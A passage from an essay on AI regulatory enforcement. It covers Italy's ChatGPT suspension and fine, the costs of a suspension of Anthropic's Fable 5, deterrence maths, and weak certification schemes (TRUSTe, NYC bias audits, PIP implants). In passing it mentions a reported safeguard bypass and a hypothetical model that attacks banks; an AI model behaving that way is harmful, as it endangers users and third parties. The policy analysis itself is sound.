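- ask users to state their age, and turn away those who said they were too young;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
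- give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about them corrected or deleted.

OpenAI could meet the remaining requirements after access returned. It had to run an information campaign by 15 May, submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and have the checks in place by 30 September.

When access returned, The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that users could keep their data out of training and that people could object through a form. The Garante acknowledged the progress and continued its investigation. OpenAI might have introduced some of these options anyway, but several closely match conditions the Garante had published two weeks earlier, so the order probably caused or hastened at least some of the changes.

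*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, a paper about the block, calls it a flawed effort by regulators who did not appreciate how the technology differs from earlier kinds. The criticism is partly fair when applied to training, because blocking Italian users for four weeks did not remove anyone's data from a model OpenAI had already trained on it. But notices, forms and age questions do not require changes to the model, and the Garante allowed for technical limits by accepting deletion where correction was impossible.

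Published conditions also make a suspension easier to evaluate. Anyone could check ChatGPT's website for the notice in May 2023. Nobody outside the talks could make a similar check for Fable 5, because the Commerce Department had not published what Anthropic needed to do. However, the Garante's conditions were weaker on results than on process. A child could pass the first age check by typing a false date of birth, and OpenAI did not have to show that fewer children were using ChatGPT.

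### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged that the company had failed to report the data leak to the regulator, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, informed people poorly and lacked an adequate system for checking users' ages. It also alleged that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

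Rome's court of first instance annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). EU privacy law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its EU base. Ireland's data protection authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

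The judge therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) emphasises. The judgment also did not concern the 2023 suspension, which OpenAI had not asked the court to annul. Neither the ruling nor the fine proves whether the suspension was justified.

The suspension got results much faster than the fine, leading to visible changes within a month. A company that is losing customers every day has a strong reason to settle quickly. The fine came nineteen months after the block and was overturned at its first full court hearing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the court had already put the fine on hold in March 2025.

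That speed is also concerning because the Garante obtained changes to a product without having to prove in court that the old version was illegal. Another authority could use the same pressure to demand changes that the law does not require, and a company might agree because it cannot afford to stay closed for as long as a court challenge would take. The early court hearings discussed in the section on suspension powers would limit this risk.

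Much of the pressure on a provider to make repairs ends when access to its system returns. If the Garante was right about the information campaign, OpenAI failed to meet a condition that fell due after access returned on 28 April. An authority should therefore require the most important repairs before it lifts a suspension and set later deadlines only for work that can safely wait.

### Recalls and reputation

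A suspension may harm the supplier long after it ends. Economists have tried to measure similar harm from product recalls using event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price with the change expected that day without the recall. Suppose a $10 billion company announces a recall and its shares fall by 5 per cent, while similar shares fall by 2 per cent. The extra 3 per cent is a loss of $300 million. If the recall itself costs $50 million, investors seem to expect another $250 million in lost sales, lawsuits and other damage.

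Jarrell and Peltzman concluded in 1985 that recalls of drugs and cars cost shareholders far more than the direct expense of the recalls. In 1988 Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls, corrected what they saw as problems in the data, and found little evidence of a significant loss. Since researchers disagreed this much about a large set of recalls, one AI company's share price after one suspension is weak evidence of what the suspension cost.

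Even a clear fall in the share price would not show how much was due to the order and how much to the fault, because investors and customers often hear about both at the same time. A model that attacks banks would lose its developer customers even if no authority acted.

A suspension's effect on a company's share price is easier to estimate if news of the fault and news of the suspension arrive on different days. Suppose a newspaper reveals the fault on Monday and the shares fall by 4 per cent, then an authority orders a suspension on Thursday and they fall by another 1 per cent. The second fall is a better estimate of the order's effect, but it is probably too low, because some investors will have guessed on Monday that an order was coming. The shares might even rise if the suspension convinces people that the danger is under control.

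### Anthropic after June

Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose during the summer of 2026, but the suspension may still have reduced it, because the company was growing fast and might have grown faster without it. If revenue rises from $50 billion to $60 billion a year but would have reached $63 billion without the suspension (illustrative figures), the suspension has cost $3 billion a year.

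Annualised revenue is also a poor measure of the revenue lost in a short interruption. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. Suppose a model brings in 10 per cent of a developer's revenue and is offline for 18 days in June. June's revenue then falls by about 6 per cent, but an annualised figure based on July does not show the loss if customers come back.

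A normal before-and-after comparison is impossible for Fable 5 because it had been on sale for only three days. Some customers who wanted it probably used an older Anthropic model instead, so Anthropic may have kept some of the revenue. Anthropic's total revenue also doesn't measure its customers' losses, and it would not have visibly changed if Legion LegalTech had gone bankrupt.

Customer records would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the fault better than total revenue would. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported affected American and foreign customers alike, but a future order based on export controls would threaten foreign customers more. If the contract renewal rate fell from 90 to 88 per cent among American customers after June, and from 90 to 82 per cent among foreign customers, the fault could explain a fall of 2 percentage points in both groups. The additional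 6 points abroad would suggest that customers feared another order. Anthropic would have to rule out other changes affecting foreign customers at the same time, such as the arrival of a cheaper local rival.

### Returning access in random order

A developer that restores access in stages could learn much more by randomizing part of the order, as the Gujarat researchers did when they assigned factories to the new audit system. Suppose 2,000 business customers are waiting, and the developer lets 1,000 of them back a week before the others. If employees in the first group complete an average of 50 tasks that week and those in the second complete 47, the extra week without the model reduced users' output by about 6 per cent.

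The developer could also ask both groups which rival products they had used, and later count how many in each group renewed their contracts. Hospitals and others who urgently need the model should get it back first, outside the lottery. A lottery of this size could not measure how many rare disasters the suspension averted, because there would probably be none in either group.

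## Testing whether certification works when enforcement is weak

A developer has to keep paying for tests, repairs and staff to keep meeting the standard for its certificate. A developer that stops paying but keeps the certificate saves money, and its customers may not notice. Whether this is worth the risk depends on how likely the developer is to get caught and what happens if it does.

### When cheating pays

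A firm that cares only about money gains by cheating when:

*c* > *p* × (*F* + *r* × *L*)

Here *c* is the cost the firm saves by cheating, *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach, and *F* is the fine. *L* is the firm's loss if a regulator suspends its product, and *r* is the chance that the regulator does so after detecting a breach. For illustration, suppose *c* is $2 million, *F* is $1 million and *L* is $10 million. The table gives the detection rate above which cheating stops paying.

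| Chance that a detected breach leads to suspension | Detection rate needed to deter the firm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 0% | No rate is high enough |

Without suspensions, the firm saves $2 million by cheating and pays at most $1 million, so it cheats even if it is sure to get caught. Hiring more auditors would not deter it. The regulator would have to raise the fine or start suspending products. Firms will judge *r* by what the regulator has done before, so if it has found 20 serious breaches and suspended nobody, its threat is weak even if the statute allows suspension. The White House accord is legally unenforceable, so only bad publicity and lost customers can deter companies from breaking it.

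Many managers would comply even when cheating is profitable, because they think it is right or because they overestimate the risk. The formula is more useful for predicting the behavior of the least scrupulous firms, which certification has to exclude.

A certification scheme can fail because penalties are weak, firms stay out of it, certifiers are lenient, or the tests miss the risk. Outsiders can look for signs of each problem, although every sign can have an innocent explanation.

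| Failure | Sign an outsider can measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms take part | Share of covered firms that have published a certificate or audit | The rule does not apply to the others |
| Certifiers are lenient | Pass rates, and how often a back-check contradicts the certifier | Strong applicants, or honest differences between testers |
| Tests miss the risk | Rate of serious incidents in certified and uncertified systems | Certified systems do riskier work |
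| Breaches go unpunished | Fines and suspensions per confirmed breach | The breaches were minor, or firms repaired them at once |

### Few firms take part

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test case for low participation, because it requires employers to publish their bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023 (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). That autumn, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants.

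The count cannot show how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers that appear to be in breach actually broke the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and some may send the notice by email. Others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself what those duties are. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, in which an outsider cannot tell a breach from an exemption. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence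 about warehouses or restaurants.

Employers also have a reason to hide an audit they have already paid for. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators use, selecting one group at less than 0.8 times the rate of another suggests possible discrimination. A tool that selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.7. Local Law 144 does not forbid that ratio, but publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had bought an audit for a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar problem among AI developers, where a firm that documents its product's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors evidence they would not get from a firm that says little.

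The city could make participation measurable by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, saying which hiring software it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. Researchers would then know how many employers ought to have an audit, and the city could check a sample of the exemptions.

### Certifiers are lenient

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to many websites. Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal, but so did companies with much worse privacy practices. In one test, giving an email address to a certified site that promised free gifts led to 485 emails a week.

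Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. He used ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal.

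In the same data, about 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites. By Bayes' rule, as applied earlier, a careful user should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

The comparison has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also penalised sites for heavy emailing and bundled spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still count as untrustworthy. Sites that collect email addresses or offer downloads have more ways to fail the tests than simpler sites do, but when Edelman repeated the analysis using only such sites, the TRUSTe sites still did worse. Users who took the seal as a general sign of safety were mistaken, though the study does not show that the seal made any site behave badly.

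TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when it first appeared, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. A strict certifier with good applicants could pass 88 per cent of them, so the reply would be a fair defence if the certified sites had turned out well. TRUSTe's handling of complaints is harder to defend. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman also cites a TRUSTe fact sheet that reported only two revoked certificates in ten years.

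Users should eventually learn to ignore a misleading seal, but Edelman suggests that this can take years if the first members are reputable and users are slow to notice who joins later. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. He had to assume that the sites had always behaved as they did when he studied them, which makes the trend less certain. Still, anyone judging an AI certificate should look at its newest holders as well as the famous firms that joined at the start.

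BBBOnLine, a competing seal, examined its applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with numbers this small the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. BBBOnLine was also slow, with a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates issued, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can therefore fail for lack of customers while a lenient one grows.

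### Tests miss the risk

An audit can follow the rules and still reveal little about the danger people care about. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not publish only flattering results. But 83 per cent were missing race or sex data for some applicants, and a few were missing it for most.

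Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, if the tool rejected them all, to 1, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the share fell to 28 per cent.

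Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law permits this when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not differ systematically between men and women, so such an audit would probably find no bias even in a badly biased tool.

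Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. The law lets employers pool their data when they use the same vendor's tool, so identical results do not prove that anyone copied or fabricated a report. An investigator would need the underlying data to tell. Either way, readers learn little from such a report about any one employer's hiring.

In a more serious case involving medical devices, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not cleared for human use, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland vouched for the product, according to Cyprus Mail (2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence later ruled that the certifier should have noticed that the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier did not match the number of implants it made (DW's *PIP breast implants*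 (2021)).

The check is simple arithmetic. If each implant takes 300 grams of gel and the factory has bought 3 tonnes of the approved kind (illustrative figures), it can have made at most 10,000 genuine implants. If it has sold 50,000, at least 40,000 of them contain something else. An AI certifier can make a similar check on a developer that claims to have run 3 million test conversations. At the five cents a conversation assumed earlier, the computing should have cost $150,000. A bill for $15,000 would suggest that the developer ran only a tenth of the tests, though it may have found a much cheaper way to run them, which the certifier can ask about.

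### Breaches go unpunished

The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement ineffective. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

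DCWP relied on complaints to find violators, but when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls went to the wrong place. Few applicants would have called anyway, because they seldom know that software has rejected them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

Even a large fine may deter few violations if reviewers miss most of them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer saves $20,000 a year by skipping the audit and that the city reviews one employer in ten. If reviewers catch every violation, the average fine for skipping is $54,750, so the employer should buy the audit. If they catch only 1 violation in 17, the average falls to about $3,200, and skipping the audit is cheaper. The true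 detection rate is unknown because the 17 problems the Comptroller found were potential violations that no court has confirmed. But the city could catch many more violations without writing a new law or raising the fine.

More inspections will not necessarily help if the regulator chooses the wrong targets. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The extra inspections also went to factories in that group at random. The factories complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues reported in the working paper that these factories were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but that the effect on more consequential outcomes was weaker. Counting only inspections and citations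 would have made the programme look much more successful than it was.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about the factories. This estimate comes from a simulation using a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

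Random checks are useful even though they may find fewer dangerous systems than checks guided by complaints and incident reports. If 5 of 100 certified AI systems are dangerous, 20 random checks will find one of them on average, while 20 guided checks might find four. But an authority that checks only suspicious systems cannot estimate how many of the others are dangerous, and a certifier that attracts no complaints may never be checked. An authority with 20 checks a year could use 15 on the most worrying systems and choose the other 5 by lottery.

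### A model of proxy compliance

Firms may also meet every visible requirement and still do little to make their products safer. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance and explain it with a model that has three stages:

1. A vendor decides how much evidence about its AI system to make available, and how much to spend on preventing harm.
2. A customer buys the system only if the evidence reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
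3. The system may cause harm. The regulator can punish the vendor only if there is usable evidence of what happened.

The vendor's expected penalty is:

*λF* × *q* × (*p* + *Δ*)

Here *λF* is the size of the penalty, and *q* is the chance of harm, which falls as the vendor spends more on safety. *p* is the chance that the vendor's disclosures or the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and *Δ* is the additional exposure from independent auditors who don't rely on the vendor for access.

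The vendor discloses only the required minimum. Its spending on safety then depends on the penalty and on how likely the evidence is to come out. A customer that would find it expensive to change vendors has less reason to monitor, because it can do little if it finds a problem. The vendor therefore expects less evidence to come out and spends less on safety.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and society would be best off if the vendor removed the whole risk.

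| Conditions | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is cheap, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheap, strong independent audits | 0% |

The main result is that sufficiently strong independent audits eliminate proxy compliance, however expensive it is to switch, but the proof assumes a penalty above zero. If the penalty in the worked example were a tenth as large, the vendor would reduce the chance of harm only from 60 to about 50 per cent, even if evidence of the harm were certain to emerge. Audits and penalties multiply each other's effect, so a regime with excellent auditors and trivial penalties can achieve very little, which is also the conclusion of the earlier deterrence calculation.

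Burnat and Davidson present their numbers as illustrations, not estimates of any real market. The model has one vendor and one period, so the vendor cannot lose customers to a safer rival or gain a bad reputation over time. Everyone in the model knows how risky the system is before the vendor acts, which is seldom true of new AI systems. The model also takes audit strength as given, although in practice vendors may lobby to weaken audits or hire auditors who ask few questions. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that a purely ceremonial audit would add little to *Δ*.

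The model makes predictions that researchers could test. If an authority improves outside evaluators' access to some systems but not others, the gap between the vendor's reported results and the evaluators' results should narrow for those systems. The New York audits are consistent with proxy compliance, since employers could meet the publication rule without changing how they hire, but nobody has measured whether the tools became fairer.

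### Back-checks and certifier liability

Back-checks have the best experimental support of any remedy, but the Gujarat audit experiment tested them only as part of a package of reforms, which together made auditors more truthful. The Comptroller's review shows that authorities need back-checks as much as certifiers do. Without the review, the public would have known only that the city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem.

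The number of back-checks needed to detect a lenient certifier depends on how lenient it is. If it wrongly passes 20 per cent of systems, ten random back-checks have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong pass, assuming they always spot one when it is there. If it wrongly passes 5 per cent, the chance is only 40 per cent, and an authority would need about 60 back-checks to raise it to 95 per cent. A certifier that assesses six frontier models a year would take ten years to provide that many cases, so its supervisor would have to study each assessment closely instead of relying on a count of wrong passes.

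Making certifiers liable would give them a financial reason to be careful. Edelman points out that TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, and that it earned a fee only for approvals. He suggests that certifiers should have to pay for serious mistakes caused by a lack of reasonable care.

The PIP case is evidence that courts can impose such liability, but that it takes a long time. One early judgment ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €5.7 million. According to the Jersey Evening Post, an appeal court overturned it in 2015, and about 1,700 women faced demands to return the money until France's highest court ordered a retrial. In February 2021 the court in Aix-en-Provence awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. A Paris court ruled in favour of 2,700 others that May, after what their lawyer called ten years of waiting.

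Other appeal courts disagreed. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the appeal judgments of 2021 reached very different results, and the highest court issued four decisions in May 2023. Awards also varied. In early 2023, 13 women won an average of €16,555 each (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

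Delay weakens the deterrent. The February 2021 award comes to at least €39 million. If a certifier values money a year from now at 90 per cent of money today (an illustrative rate), it will treat a €39 million payment ten years away as worth about €14 million when deciding how carefully to inspect. It will discount the sum further if it thinks it might win the case.

The French cases eventually produced a clearer duty. In 2024, France's highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). An AI law could state such a duty from the start, requiring a certifier to visit without notice when, for example, a developer's computing bill did not match its test records.

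None of this shows that liability made certifiers more careful, and it could also make them more timid. Fear of legal consequences has reportedly discouraged notified bodies from testing medical software themselves. A certifier that is liable for every missed fault may refuse to assess the most dangerous systems, or issue certificates that guarantee almost nothing. Limiting liability to carelessness and requiring insurance would reduce this problem, if courts can tell a careless test from a careful one that missed a fault.

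### Registers and whistleblowers

Local Law 144 has no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits on employers' websites. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues left one report out of their data because somebody removed it before they had saved a proper copy. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the authority, which would keep old and new versions on one public site in a machine-readable format. Each audit would also state the tool's version number, when the employer first used it and the period the data covers.

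A register like this would make other remedies easier to apply. A journalist could use it to calculate each auditor's pass rate in an afternoon. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards, but no published audit in which it reported a failure. That could mean that its clients have good tools, that they hide bad results, or that the auditor is lenient. If employers had to submit every audit they commissioned, hidden failures would be a less likely explanation.

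Publishing information about a certification scheme does not by itself make anyone act on it. TRUSTe published its complaint statistics, which Edelman used to show how rarely it disciplined members, but TRUSTe continued to sell seals. There is good evidence that schemes without a register are harder to check, but much less evidence that adding one improves the behaviour of member firms.

There is even less evidence on whistleblower protection. The New York case suggests that insiders know things a register would miss. Auditors knew that some employers had bought audits and withheld them, which outsiders could not have learned from the employers' websites. Protection would therefore need to cover people who work for certifiers as well as developers, and override confidentiality clauses in audit contracts. The wider whistleblower protections that California's panel recommended might cover many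 of these people, depending on the wording. Whether they would then come forward is unknown. Even if an auditor keeps her job after reporting a client, other developers may all refuse to hire her firm.

### Whether weak schemes prepare the way for better ones

One argument for weak schemes is that they train auditors and build records that a stronger law can use later. New York's experience partly supports this. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations that had carried out Local Law 144 audits, in a field that California's business groups considered almost non-existent. The city also learned from the law's failures. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Legislators elsewhere can now avoid several of the same mistakes.

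The records are much less useful than they could have been. In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62 per cent, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. They found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13. A future regulator could not use this collection to find out whether hiring tools had become fairer.

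Auditors can also learn the wrong skills. If nobody checks their work, the successful ones may be those who produce an acceptable report at the lowest price. An auditor who has spent three years filling gaps with random numbers is no better prepared for a serious audit than a newcomer, and may be harder to retrain.

Weak schemes can even delay the stronger law they are meant to prepare for. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals, including TRUSTe's, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped found TRUSTe, told the commission that same year that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. TRUSTe's members became less trustworthy over the following years, by Edelman's measure.

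Legislators can make the defence more credible by setting a date on which penalties begin, requiring certifiers to keep their raw results until then, and testing certifiers on systems with known faults. California could apply such a test to its own voluntary scheme. A later law could build on that scheme if, by 2028, the state has designated several IVOs, knows how many planted faults each one can find, and holds records detailed enough for a second team to repeat the assessments. If the state has only a list of IVOs and their annual reports, it will still have to start testing the certifiers and collecting those records.
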